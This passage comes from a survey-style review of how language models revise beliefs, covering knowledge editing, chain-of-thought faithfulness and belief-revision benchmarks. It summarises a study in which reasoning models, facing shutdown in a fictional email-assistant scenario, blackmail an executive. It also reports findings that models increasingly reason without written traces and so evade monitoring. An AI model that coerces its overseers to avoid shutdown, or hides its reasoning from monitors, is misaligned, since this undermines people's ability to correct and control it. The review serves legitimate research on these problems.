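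Wu and colleagues also show a model making a mistake after applying an edit correctly. The edited fact is that NASA makes the Volkswagen Caddy, and the model is asked where the manufacturer has its headquarters. Reason-KE uses this fact but places NASA's headquarters in Houston instead of Washington. The mistake is about NASA, so no edit about the Caddy could have prevented it, though the paper presents it as old knowledge overriding the new fact.

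A wrong step matters even when the final answer is right, because another question may depend on that step. A right answer after a wrong step may also mean that the trace didn't produce the answer, which researchers can test by altering the trace.

### When stored facts conflict

MeLLo compares each draft answer with a stored fact, but never compares the stored facts with one another. If two people add contradictory corrections, the answer depends on which correction the retriever returns. Liu and colleagues counted 998 such conflicts in the original 3,000-question version of MQuAKE.

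Deng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, give the example of one edit that changes K-pop's origin to Turkey and another that changes it to Germany. An earlier method, KEDKG, stores edited facts in a single graph, so it has to discard one of the two. The paper's own method, CAPE-KG, stores the original facts in a base layer and each question's edits in a separate layer on top, so it can keep both edits because it never uses them together.

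With GPT-3.5, CAPE-KG's accuracy stayed at about 79% whether it had one question's edits or all of them, while KEDKG's fell from 68.0% to 49.1%. But "consistency" here means only that the edits for one question don't interfere with those for another. The system will still place the origin of K-pop in Turkey for one question and in Germany for the next. That suits separate customers who each want their own facts, but an operator who wants one model to have a single coherent view of the world would still have the conflict, and it would be harder to notice.

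Deng and colleagues also fix a less obvious source of inconsistency. When KEDKG can't match a sub-question to an entity in its graph, the model answers from memory and may give the old fact. CAPE-KG checks whether the sub-question concerns an edited relation and, if so, puts the whole edit into the prompt. Removing CAPE-KG's retrieval component lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 53.3%, a much larger drop than removing either of its other components caused.

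### Why solving chains does not show closure

Solving every MQuAKE question would show that a model can combine new facts with facts it already knows. But closure and consistency apply to all of an agent's commitments together, and the methods above answer one question at a time without comparing answers across questions.

This matters because the facts behind each answer depend on what the retriever returned and what the model recalled for that particular wording. Answers to different questions can therefore contradict each other, which would be impossible if they all followed validly from the same consistent set of facts. A model might correctly answer "Major League Soccer" when asked about the league of Messi's club, then answer "France" when asked in which country he plays his home matches, because it treated the second question as a single step and recalled the old answer. MeLLo keeps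 no record of the first exchange that could be used to detect the conflict.

CHECK's results show how much the wording of a question matters. MQuAKE words each question three ways and counts it as solved if at least one wording is answered correctly. With Vicuna 7B, CHECK solved 47.6% of the questions but answered only 30.9% of the individual wordings correctly, which averages to about 1.95 correct answers per solved question. Since every solved question has at least one correct answer and the average is below two, CHECK must have answered at least one wording incorrectly in more than half of the questions it solved.

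A model that is highly accurate on single questions can still give conflicting answers. Suppose an edit has 20 consequences that someone might ask about, which is typical of RippleEdits, and a model gets each one right 95.5% of the time, the average for *Reason-KE++*. If the errors were independent, it would get all 20 right for about 40% of edits. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure could be higher, but a test that averages over separate questions doesn't measure it.

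A contradiction check can miss some consequences of a new fact even when the retriever and the model both work correctly. If someone asks where Messi lives, the model drafts "Paris", and the retriever returns the sentence about Inter Miami. The two don't strictly contradict each other, so MeLLo keeps the draft. To match a Bayesian agent, the model would have to estimate how likely the draft is given the new fact.

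An operator could have the system save its conclusions in the store, so that "Messi plays in Major League Soccer" is available for later questions. Answers would then draw on more of the same facts. But a wrong conclusion could affect many answers. The store would also need to record which edit each conclusion came from, so that withdrawing an edit also removed the conclusions derived from it.

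## Whether changing the trace changes the answer

Changing "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" to "Messi plays for Inter Miami" in a model's reasoning trace corrects its answer about which league he plays in only if the model uses that step. The model may have already determined the answer, Ligue 1, before writing the step, or it may generate the old club again a few lines later. The answer would then still be wrong despite the correction in the trace.

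A trace is faithful if it reports what the model relied on, and influential if changing it changes the answer. A trace can have one property without the other. Correcting a belief by revising the trace works only if the trace is influential. Faithfulness helps the editor find the step to correct, because the editor can't find a step in the trace if the model relied on it without writing it down.

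### A cause the trace does not mention

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied traces that are influential but not faithful. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The hints always favored a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times in each condition, and the researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint clearly worked:

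P(answer = X | hint for X) − P(answer = X | no hint) > 0.10

For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, added the trace's first sentence after it, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the transplanted trace, so the hint had not acted only on the final answer. The increase was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. Each sentence was slightly biased, but not enough to cause backtracking in a model that had never seen the hint. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

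Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their view, the model really is reasoning, but the hint biases which facts it recalls and when it reconsiders. On the rival view, the model picks the answer first and then invents reasons for it. Macar and colleagues point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be odd if the model simply adopted them. They selected questions and traces where the hint had worked, so the experiment shows how such a bias spreads through a trace but doesn't measure how common it is.

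A second experiment found the same pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate, whose name suggested a particular gender and ethnicity. The traces almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity, yet differences in which sentences they contained accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men. This estimate comes from a regression and was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

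Deleting a false statement from the context therefore doesn't undo its effects if the reasoning it influenced remains. An outdated belief in the weights might act the same way. A model that believes Messi lives in Paris could recall facts about France without writing the belief down, so an editor looking for a false sentence would not find one.

### Measuring what one sentence contributes

The obvious way to test a sentence's influence is to remove it and let the model continue. But the model may write the same thing again later, which makes an important sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore use two measures. Let Sᵢ be the sentence at position i, and Tᵢ the sentence the model writes there when it tries again. The sign ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning, as judged by a model that compares sentences:

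importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ P(answer | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ P(answer | Sᵢ) ]

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ P(answer | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ P(answer | Sᵢ) ]

D_KL is again the gap between two sets of probabilities. The first formula requires only that the replacement sentence differ from the original. The second also requires that nothing similar to the original appear later in the trace.

Suppose a trace contains "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain", and the model then answers "Ligue 1" 90% of the time and "Major League Soccer" 10% of the time. If the sentence is removed and doesn't reappear, those figures are 30% and 70%. But in 80% of attempts to remove it, the model writes it again later and answers with the original probabilities. Over all attempts, the probability of "Ligue 1" is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The sentence's importance is about 0.06, while its importance++ is about 1.03.

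A third measure, resilience, counts how many removals a sentence's content survives:

1. Regenerate the trace from the sentence's position.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, add one to the score and regenerate again from that sentence.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a set number of rounds.

As with contraction in AGM, removing one statement may not be enough, because the earlier text and the weights can restore a deleted sentence.

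Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant is about to be shut down and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and regenerated the rest of the trace 100 times from each sentence. All kinds of sentences scored about equally on simple importance, but sentences that formed a plan stood out on importance++, while statements about survival scored only 0.001 to 0.003. The statements about survival also stopped reappearing after about one to four removals.

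Deleting "My primary goal is survival" would have done almost nothing to prevent the blackmail, even though the sentence seems to explain the behavior. The researchers tested only the effect of the text, so they don't claim that self-preservation plays no part inside the models. The result also comes from a single scenario.

### Sentences the model might have written itself

An alteration is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. The off-policy sentences were written by a person, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. They got the on-policy sentences by sampling many continuations from the model at the chosen point and keeping those with the intended meaning.

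Off-policy sentences had effects near zero on how often the models chose blackmail, or whistleblowing in a second scenario. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behavior. The immediate reactions differed much less. These are the results for the blackmail scenario, judged from the 128 characters before and after each insertion:

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
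|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

A handwritten sentence changed the model's next lines almost as often as a resampled one, but rarely changed the decision. The model presumably often returned to its earlier plan. New plans weren't always better, either. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about the executive's passcode and turned to exploiting his affair.

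The model has no record of who wrote a sentence in its reasoning trace. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, note that an edited trace therefore has exactly the same effect as an identical trace the model wrote itself. The advantage of on-policy sentences must come from their wording and how well they fit what precedes them.

This is a problem for corrections, because a fact that contradicts the weights is off-policy almost by definition. If a model would name Inter Miami at a given step once in 10,000 attempts, an editor would need about 10,000 samples to get an on-policy sentence that names the club. If the editor first stated the transfer in the context, the model would be likely to write that sentence when the trace was regenerated from that step. No experiment described here has compared this method with overwriting the step.

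However, the near-zero effects may not apply to factual steps. "Messi plays for Inter Miami" supplies a value that the next step needs, like a carry in multiplication, whereas "But is that ethical?" gives the model something to consider. EditCoT helps models answer multi-hop questions, even though Macar and colleagues cite it as an example of off-policy editing.

Other kinds of edit also have large effects. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia wrote rules that check a trace during generation and intervene when it breaks a medical protocol. A rule can replace a phrase, go back and try another continuation, or insert a required statement. When several wordings c are acceptable, the system picks the one with the highest log P(c | preceding text), which favors text the model might have written. On cases of sudden hearing loss caused by inner-ear or nerve damage, an 8-billion-parameter medical model followed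 the protocol 25.1% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 83.5% with the rules.

The rules stay active throughout, so they can catch an error that comes back, which a single insertion cannot. But the result comes from one model on one task, with cases built from templates, and the comparison doesn't isolate how much the choice of wording contributed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had lowered the model's score from 54.5%, so part of the gain only made up for that drop.

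Deleting text can work too. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, took traces that had ended in wrong answers to mathematics problems and removed a line of reasoning that the model had tried and abandoned. They then had the model continue from what was left:

| Model | Branch removed | Accuracy with the branch | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% |
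| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% |

Abandoned reasoning apparently continues to influence a model. Replacing the abandoned branch with a short summary helped less than deleting it. Some of the improvement may come from the researchers' choice of traces. All of them had gone wrong, so returning to an earlier point would probably have helped regardless of which text it removed. Still, the result suggests that an editor who corrects a step should delete the reasoning based on the original step instead of leaving it with a note that it was mistaken.

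### How models recover from altered steps

Large reasoning models are good at ignoring errors that others insert into their traces. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They altered each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model continue eight times from each altered version. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

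They made seven kinds of alteration. The last column gives the average increase in the length of the trace, which varied with the point of the alteration:

| Alteration | Intended as | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | Harmless | 35–60% |
| A paraphrase of the trace so far | Harmless | 15–51% |
| Random characters | Noise | 73–105% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | Noise | 218–239% |
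| A wrong reasoning step | Misleading | 41–68% |
| An invented mathematical fact | Misleading | 45–83% |
| The start of reasoning on another topic | Misleading | 88–108% |

The models recovered nearly perfectly in most cases. Early alterations did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models still answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

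The paper's introduction reports that traces grew by up to 250% in some settings, but a few increases were much larger, including 665% for the smallest model after a Wikipedia paragraph. The averages also overstate the typical increase, because one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a harmless step. For seven of the nine models, an invented fact added only 11% to 21%.

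Models usually recovered by expressing doubt. In one problem, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the question. Normally, about 15% of sentences in a trace express doubt. That share rose sharply after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was only slightly higher in traces that ended correctly than in those that ended incorrectly, so doubt alone doesn't ensure recovery.

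Paraphrasing was the exception. It kept the trace's content but removed many of its hesitations, leaving doubt in only 6.8% of sentences, and the model continued in the same confident style. Most models then wrote much shorter traces, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after each alteration raised the recovery rate by up to 20.5 percentage points when the inserted text was about another topic, but by only about one point when it was a false fact.

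On these problems, the answer depended much more on the weights of the model that finished the trace than on which model started it. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ recovered from altered traces at least 97% of the time, even when the smallest model had written them. The smallest model recovered only 65% to 68% of the time, even when continuing QwQ's traces.

### Whether the same doubt rejects true corrections

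Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so the weights could supply the right answer and the misleading insertions were wrong. Correcting an outdated belief reverses this, because the inserted statement is right and the weights are wrong. The same habit would probably work against the correction, though the study did not test this. A model that reads "Messi plays for Inter Miami" in its trace may write "Wait, he plays for Paris Saint-Germain" and go on to say that he plays in Ligue 1.

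Such a response could be rational. Suppose the weights give Inter Miami a probability of 1%, and a statement without a source is ten times as likely to appear in the trace if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the statement raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. A dated news report that is a thousand times as likely to appear if the transfer happened would raise the probability to about 91%. A model should therefore be less likely to reverse a correction that cites a source than an overwritten sentence.

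The evidence so far is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that models often questioned absurd edits retrieved from an edit store, and that the model expressing the most doubt gave the fewest right answers. But models have also continued from hints planted in their traces as though they had written the hints themselves.

A direct test would separate the effect of a statement's truth from the effect of its conflict with the model's weights. For each model, an experimenter could collect facts that changed after its training cut-off, such as real transfers, and match each with an invented change to a similar fact. Beforehand, the model should assign the true and invented statements the same low probability. The experimenter would insert each statement at the same point in a trace, with the same phrasing, and let the model continue many times. Inserting a third group of true statements that the model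 already believes would show how much disruption any insertion causes.

Models will reject the true and the invented changes equally often if their doubt depends only on conflict with the weights, but will keep more of the true ones if they can recognize plausible news. Repeating the test with a source in the context for only some statements would show whether evidence can overcome the doubt. The test would measure the answer to a dependent question, such as which league Messi plays in.

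The paraphrasing result suggests that an editor might make corrections persist by rewriting the whole trace in a confident style, which could suppress the doubt that leads the model to reject a new fact. This is risky because it would also suppress the doubt that leads the model to catch ordinary mistakes, including the editor's.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

An edit can also come too late, after the model has committed to an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated when nine models committed to their answers across seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and treated the model as committed if the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet.

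The alignment score is the share of steps on which the model's commitment to an answer matches the answer's presence in the text. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model becomes committed at step 3, and the answer first appears in the text at step 10. The two match on steps 1, 2 and 10, so alignment is 30%. The average over all models and problem sets was 61.9%, but one model scored 91% on a set of explicit logic puzzles, and another scored 4% on a set of planning problems.

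In 58.0% of the mismatches Li and colleagues detected, the internal signal had already stabilized while the model kept writing steps that looked like deliberation. They replaced these steps to test whether they mattered, and the share of correct final answers barely changed. Replacing neighboring or randomly chosen steps reduced accuracy more. Cutting the trace off at one of the deliberation-like steps left accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random point.

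Correcting one of these later steps would probably not change the answer, which fits von Recum and colleagues' finding that earlier alterations have larger effects. Reading the trace isn't enough to identify such steps, since language models given only the text usually misclassified them.

A trace can be useful even if it doesn't reliably show when the answer formed. Alignment tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy most, though the planning problems account for much of that correlation. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model settles early on an outdated answer, which is the situation that matters most for correcting beliefs.

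### Self-revision without new evidence

A model can revise its own trace, but it does so with the same weights that produced the mistake. *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) tested self-revision on a small model without special training in reasoning. The model solved a problem, criticized its solution and wrote a new one. Accuracy rose from 47.2% to 50.6%. In the same study, sampling six solutions and choosing the most common answer gave 64.9%.

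Write a for the accuracy before revision, f for the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b for the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is then:

a + (1 − a)f − ab

Revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. This happens when (1 − a)f is larger than ab, where a is the accuracy before revision, f is the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b is the fraction of right answers that it breaks. A small gain such as 3.4 points could mean that the model changed few answers, or that it fixed many and broke almost as many.

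Larger reasoning models are better at finding mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues had several models locate the first error in a flawed solution. On problems that involve tracking shuffled objects, QwQ found it 94.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, which has no built-in reasoning. But a model can find this kind of error by comparing each step with the ones before it. That method wouldn't catch an outdated fact such as "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain", which conflicts with nothing else in an outdated trace. Feng and colleagues also compared traces for the same question and found that, for most models, traces with a larger share of review had less accurate answers.

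Comparing several traces gives a model more information than a single trace does. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PACER, in which a model solves a problem many times and a program summarizes the leading answers, with the number of traces supporting each and one line of reasoning for each. The model then reviews every trace once using this summary. On a set of 30 competition problems, GPT-OSS solved 28 with this step and 25 without it.

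PACER can correct an error that occurs in only some traces, but it can't supply a fact that the weights lack, because all the traces come from the same model. If 95 out of 100 traces place Messi in Paris, the summary will show strong support for Paris, and the review may change the answer in the other five.

### Reasoning that is never written down

A trace can be revised only if the model produces one, and newer models can solve harder problems without one. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, says some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

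According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The models the institute had tested earlier could do this only for problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes.

The trend may continue as models improve. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without a trace, as do models with certain changes to their architecture.

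A model that can combine two facts without writing out its reasoning may name Messi's league without first writing "Messi plays for Inter Miami." An editor then has no written step to correct. A context edit can still work, because the new fact is in the input. A weight edit can also work if it puts the fact in a form that the model's next internal step can use. When the model does write a trace, changing it may affect the answer less, because the model could reach the answer without it.

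Training might restore some of the connection between trace and answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. The quantity they use, mutual information, is the amount by which reading the trace r reduces uncertainty about the answer a:

I(r; a) = H(a) − H(a | r)

H stands for uncertainty. They report that the training made the trace more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose traces had not been degraded beforehand. But mutual information is symmetric, so it is just as high when a model chooses an answer first and then writes a trace to match as when it derives the answer from the trace. Correcting the trace would correct the answer only in the second case, and telling the two apart still requires changing the trace and seeing what the model does next.

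## Whether revisions made in context obey the postulates

A user can tell a model that Messi has joined Inter Miami without editing its weights or reasoning trace. The model then has to work out which of its other conclusions should change. Researchers test this by giving a model some premises, asking for a conclusion, adding or withdrawing a premise, and asking again. They can usually calculate the right answer because the relevant premises are all in the prompt, which is rarely possible for beliefs the model learned in training.

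### Keeping and changing conclusions

In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) adapted an early test of this kind, Belief-R, from a psychology experiment. A model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late there. The researchers then add a third premise. In one version, she will study late if the library stays open, and most people withdraw the conclusion because the library might close. In another, she will study late if she has textbooks to read, and most people keep the conclusion because this only adds another reason to study.

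The researchers tested about 30 models on 1,074 questions where the model should drop its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it, then averaged the accuracy on the two groups. The best models scored about 50%, which a model could also get by always keeping or always dropping its conclusion. Models that did well on one group usually did badly on the other, and asking them to reason step by step made little difference.

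The models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are now old, and the test is open to objection. In classical logic, "she will study late if the library stays open" doesn't make an open library a requirement, so the original conclusion still follows. AGM's vacuity postulate also requires the agent to keep it, because the new premise contradicts nothing. The expected answer depends on guessing why someone would mention the library's hours. Five annotators judged each question, and the researchers dropped the roughly 35% on which fewer than four agreed. Some models may have lost marks for taking the premises literally.

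Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona (2025), in *ReviseQA*, instead added and removed explicit facts and rules over several turns of conversation, and found that models often failed to stay consistent. *DeltaLogic* makes one small change to a logic problem and tests whether models recognize if the earlier conclusion still holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, point out that ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change, and that removing a supporting premise in DeltaLogic always makes the answer "unknown". So neither test can detect a model that abandons a conclusion whenever one of several reasons for it is removed.

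### Minimal change and unrelated beliefs

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests models directly against the theory with 2,400 artificial scenarios covering six postulates for a single revision and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision. All seven models tested met success and consistency at high rates, by accepting the new statement and avoiding contradictions. But they systematically violated inclusion and "preservation", the two conditions that limit how much else may change. The benchmark describes inclusion as minimal change and "preservation" as the stability of unrelated beliefs.

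The result for inclusion is hard to interpret because every revision satisfies that postulate when the new statement contradicts the old beliefs. For example, an agent could hear about Messi's transfer, conclude that Paris is in Spain, and still satisfy inclusion.

The benchmark's abstract gives no separate rule for scoring inclusion when the new statement contradicts the old ones. If the benchmark follows AGM strictly, all the violations must come from scenarios without a contradiction, and the models are failing at the easier kind of revision. If it instead requires the agent to give up no more than it must, the violations may also come from scenarios with a contradiction. That stricter requirement would be sensible because it would rule out an agent that discards everything it knew, but it isn't AGM's inclusion postulate.

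"Preservation" is ambiguous too. Philosophers often use it to mean the part of vacuity that requires an agent to keep its old beliefs when nothing contradicts them. AGM-Bench lists vacuity separately, and its description of preservation is closer to Parikh's relevance condition. On that reading, models fail a condition that the eight postulates don't impose but anyone making a correction would want.

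Over several revisions, models kept information that the scenario had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over several. Because they started with higher scores, their faster decline doesn't necessarily mean they finished with lower ones. Both came out in January 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

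### Withdrawing a reason but keeping the conclusion

Park and colleagues studied retraction in November 2026 with a simple task. The model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one case, candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 points and priority, and C has 5 points. The model answers B. They then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, who has the highest score. In a matching case, A has 9 points and B has 7, so withdrawing the statement should change the answer to A.

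They also adapted three existing sets of problems. In bAbI, the model tracks where people are from reports of their movements. FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical reasoning. In one ProofWriter-style example, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the researchers withdraw the fact that Anne is blue, it still follows that she is quiet, because she is kind.

These are the average results for ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters:

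| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

In the first task, every model chose the right candidate at the start, so the later errors come from the retraction. The models changed the direct answer in more than half of the cases where it should have stayed the same.

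This is a failure of contraction, which should remove only "B has priority" and whatever would still imply it. If A has the highest score, choosing B would imply that B has priority, so contraction should remove that choice too. But if B has the highest score, choosing B implies nothing about priority, and the rule and the scores still support the choice, given the task's convention that nobody has priority unless the text says so. By closure, an agent that keeps the rule and the scores must then keep the choice.

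Some written reasoning shows the mistake. After the researchers withdrew a candidate's priority, a few models treated that candidate as disqualified and compared only the other two. With Messi, the equivalent error would be to read about his transfer in both a club announcement and a newspaper report, learn that the newspaper had retracted its story, and conclude that he was still in Paris.

AGM doesn't specify how an agent should keep track of such reasons. As Almeida and Casals observe, a belief set doesn't distinguish beliefs that the agent derived from those it started with. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stores the justifications for each belief and can check whether any of them still hold. A language model has the original text in its context, but it isn't guaranteed to work out the answer again.

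Individual models varied widely around the averages. Llama 3.1 8B kept the right candidate 91.1% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17.1%. The logic results are also less clear than the candidate-choice results, because the models got many of the original problems wrong. On FOLIO, the right answer after a damaging retraction is always "unknown", and the models were more accurate on these cases than on the original questions. They may simply have leaned towards "unknown" after any retraction. The FOLIO test cases are also variations on only 24 source problems.

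In every task, reasoning helped when the answer should have stayed the same. But the reasoning was only a brief explanation before the answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length. The model always gave its first answer without reasoning, so its higher accuracy on bAbI after the retraction was probably due to the reasoning rather than the retraction.

One possible explanation is that the model's earlier answer misleads it. Park and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the prompt's last token to that answer. In the task of choosing a candidate, this raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points when the answer should have stayed the same, while blocking attention to the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. The effects differed in the other tasks, and information could still reach the model by other routes, so this is weak evidence about the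 cause.

Instructions improved accuracy only slightly. For example, the researchers told five of the models to exclude the withdrawn evidence and keep the previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. Averaged over the four tasks, such instructions raised direct accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the answer should have stayed the same, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful.

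Finetuning worked much better, but mostly on the task it covered. After training on 1,000 examples of choosing a candidate, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 99.8% of the time. When the answer should have stayed the same, training on each of the other tasks raised the five models' average accuracy on that task by 31.5 to 53.2 points. But training only on choosing a candidate raised accuracy on the other tasks by just 2.0 to 6.0 points, and Llama 3.1 8B got worse on FOLIO. The models may have learned what a right answer looks like in each task without learning a general way to reconsider evidence.

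### Tracking everything that remains possible

A single answer reveals only part of what a model believes. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the model list every hypothesis still consistent with the evidence, much as an AGM agent keeps a set of possible worlds. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, has two tasks: finding the rule behind a series of number triples and finding the fault in an electrical circuit.

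Suppose a circuit has two resistors in parallel, R1 and R2, and either could be broken or short-circuited. Current flows in the main circuit but not through R1, so either R1 is broken or R2 is short-circuited. A measured voltage across R1 then rules out the short circuit, so R1 must be broken. If a later message corrects that voltage to zero, the model has to drop this conclusion and return to the short circuit in R2, which it had ruled out.

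BeliefTrack measures three failures, which correspond loosely to conditions from the theory:

| Failure | What happens | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Failed Stay | The evidence adds nothing new, but the model doesn't keep the right list | Vacuity |
| Failed Update | The model doesn't reach the right list after someone corrects earlier evidence | DP2 |
| Failed Isolation | Irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority, makes the model replace a right list with a wrong one | Parikh's relevance condition |

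Xu and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each problem and counted a failure if any attempt went wrong. This makes the rates look high. A model that failed 19% of independent attempts would fail about 47% of problems. These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
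| No intervention | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Instructions to track beliefs | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

The instructions told the model to keep a list of valid evidence, check every hypothesis against it, and restore hypotheses when a correction removed the reason for excluding them. Even so, this model failed to update more often in both tasks.

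Reinforcement learning rewarded the overlap between the model's list Ŝ and the correct list S\*:

R = |Ŝ ∩ S\*| / |Ŝ ∪ S\*|

If two faults are still possible and the model lists only one of them, it gets a reward of 1/2. The reward gives partial credit and penalizes the model for ruling out too many faults or too few.

The training reduced failure rates by an average of 70.9% across two models and two tasks. The average reduction was about 86% on the task used for training and about 55% on the other task. This is much better transfer than Park and colleagues found, but it was probably made easier because in both of BeliefTrack's tasks the model has to name the remaining items from a fixed list. The trained models also became better at ignoring irrelevant text, even though their training examples contained none.

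Untrained models failed more often when more turns separated the mistaken evidence from its correction. Revision is therefore likely to be less reliable when an operator corrects a fact late in a long conversation than when they correct it immediately.

Xu and colleagues also found that a model can rank the right hypothesis first when asked to order them all, yet leave it off its list of possibilities. Part of the problem is therefore that the model sometimes fails to include what it has worked out in its answer. They then took the average difference between the internal states of the trained and untrained models and added it to the untrained model's states. This cut the untrained model's failure rates by 46.1% on average without changing any weights, though the reduction was much smaller for circuits than for rules.

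In these tasks the researchers specify exactly what counts as evidence. In ordinary conversation, a user's objection may be pressure or a legitimate correction, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter too strictly could ignore both.

### Updating probabilities

Messi's transfer makes it likely, but not certain, that he lives in the United States, so a model also needs to revise degrees of belief. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the updates that models made in context with those that Bayes' theorem predicted from the models' own probabilities. All the models had been trained only to predict text, and the larger and more capable ones were more coherent.

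*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026, with and without reasoning. In its main task, ProteinWorld, a model chooses experiments and reads the results to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and describes how each class affects the results, so Bayes' rule determines the correct probabilities after each experiment.

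Without reasoning, all five models drifted away from the Bayesian answer after a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave the correct class was more than 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability.

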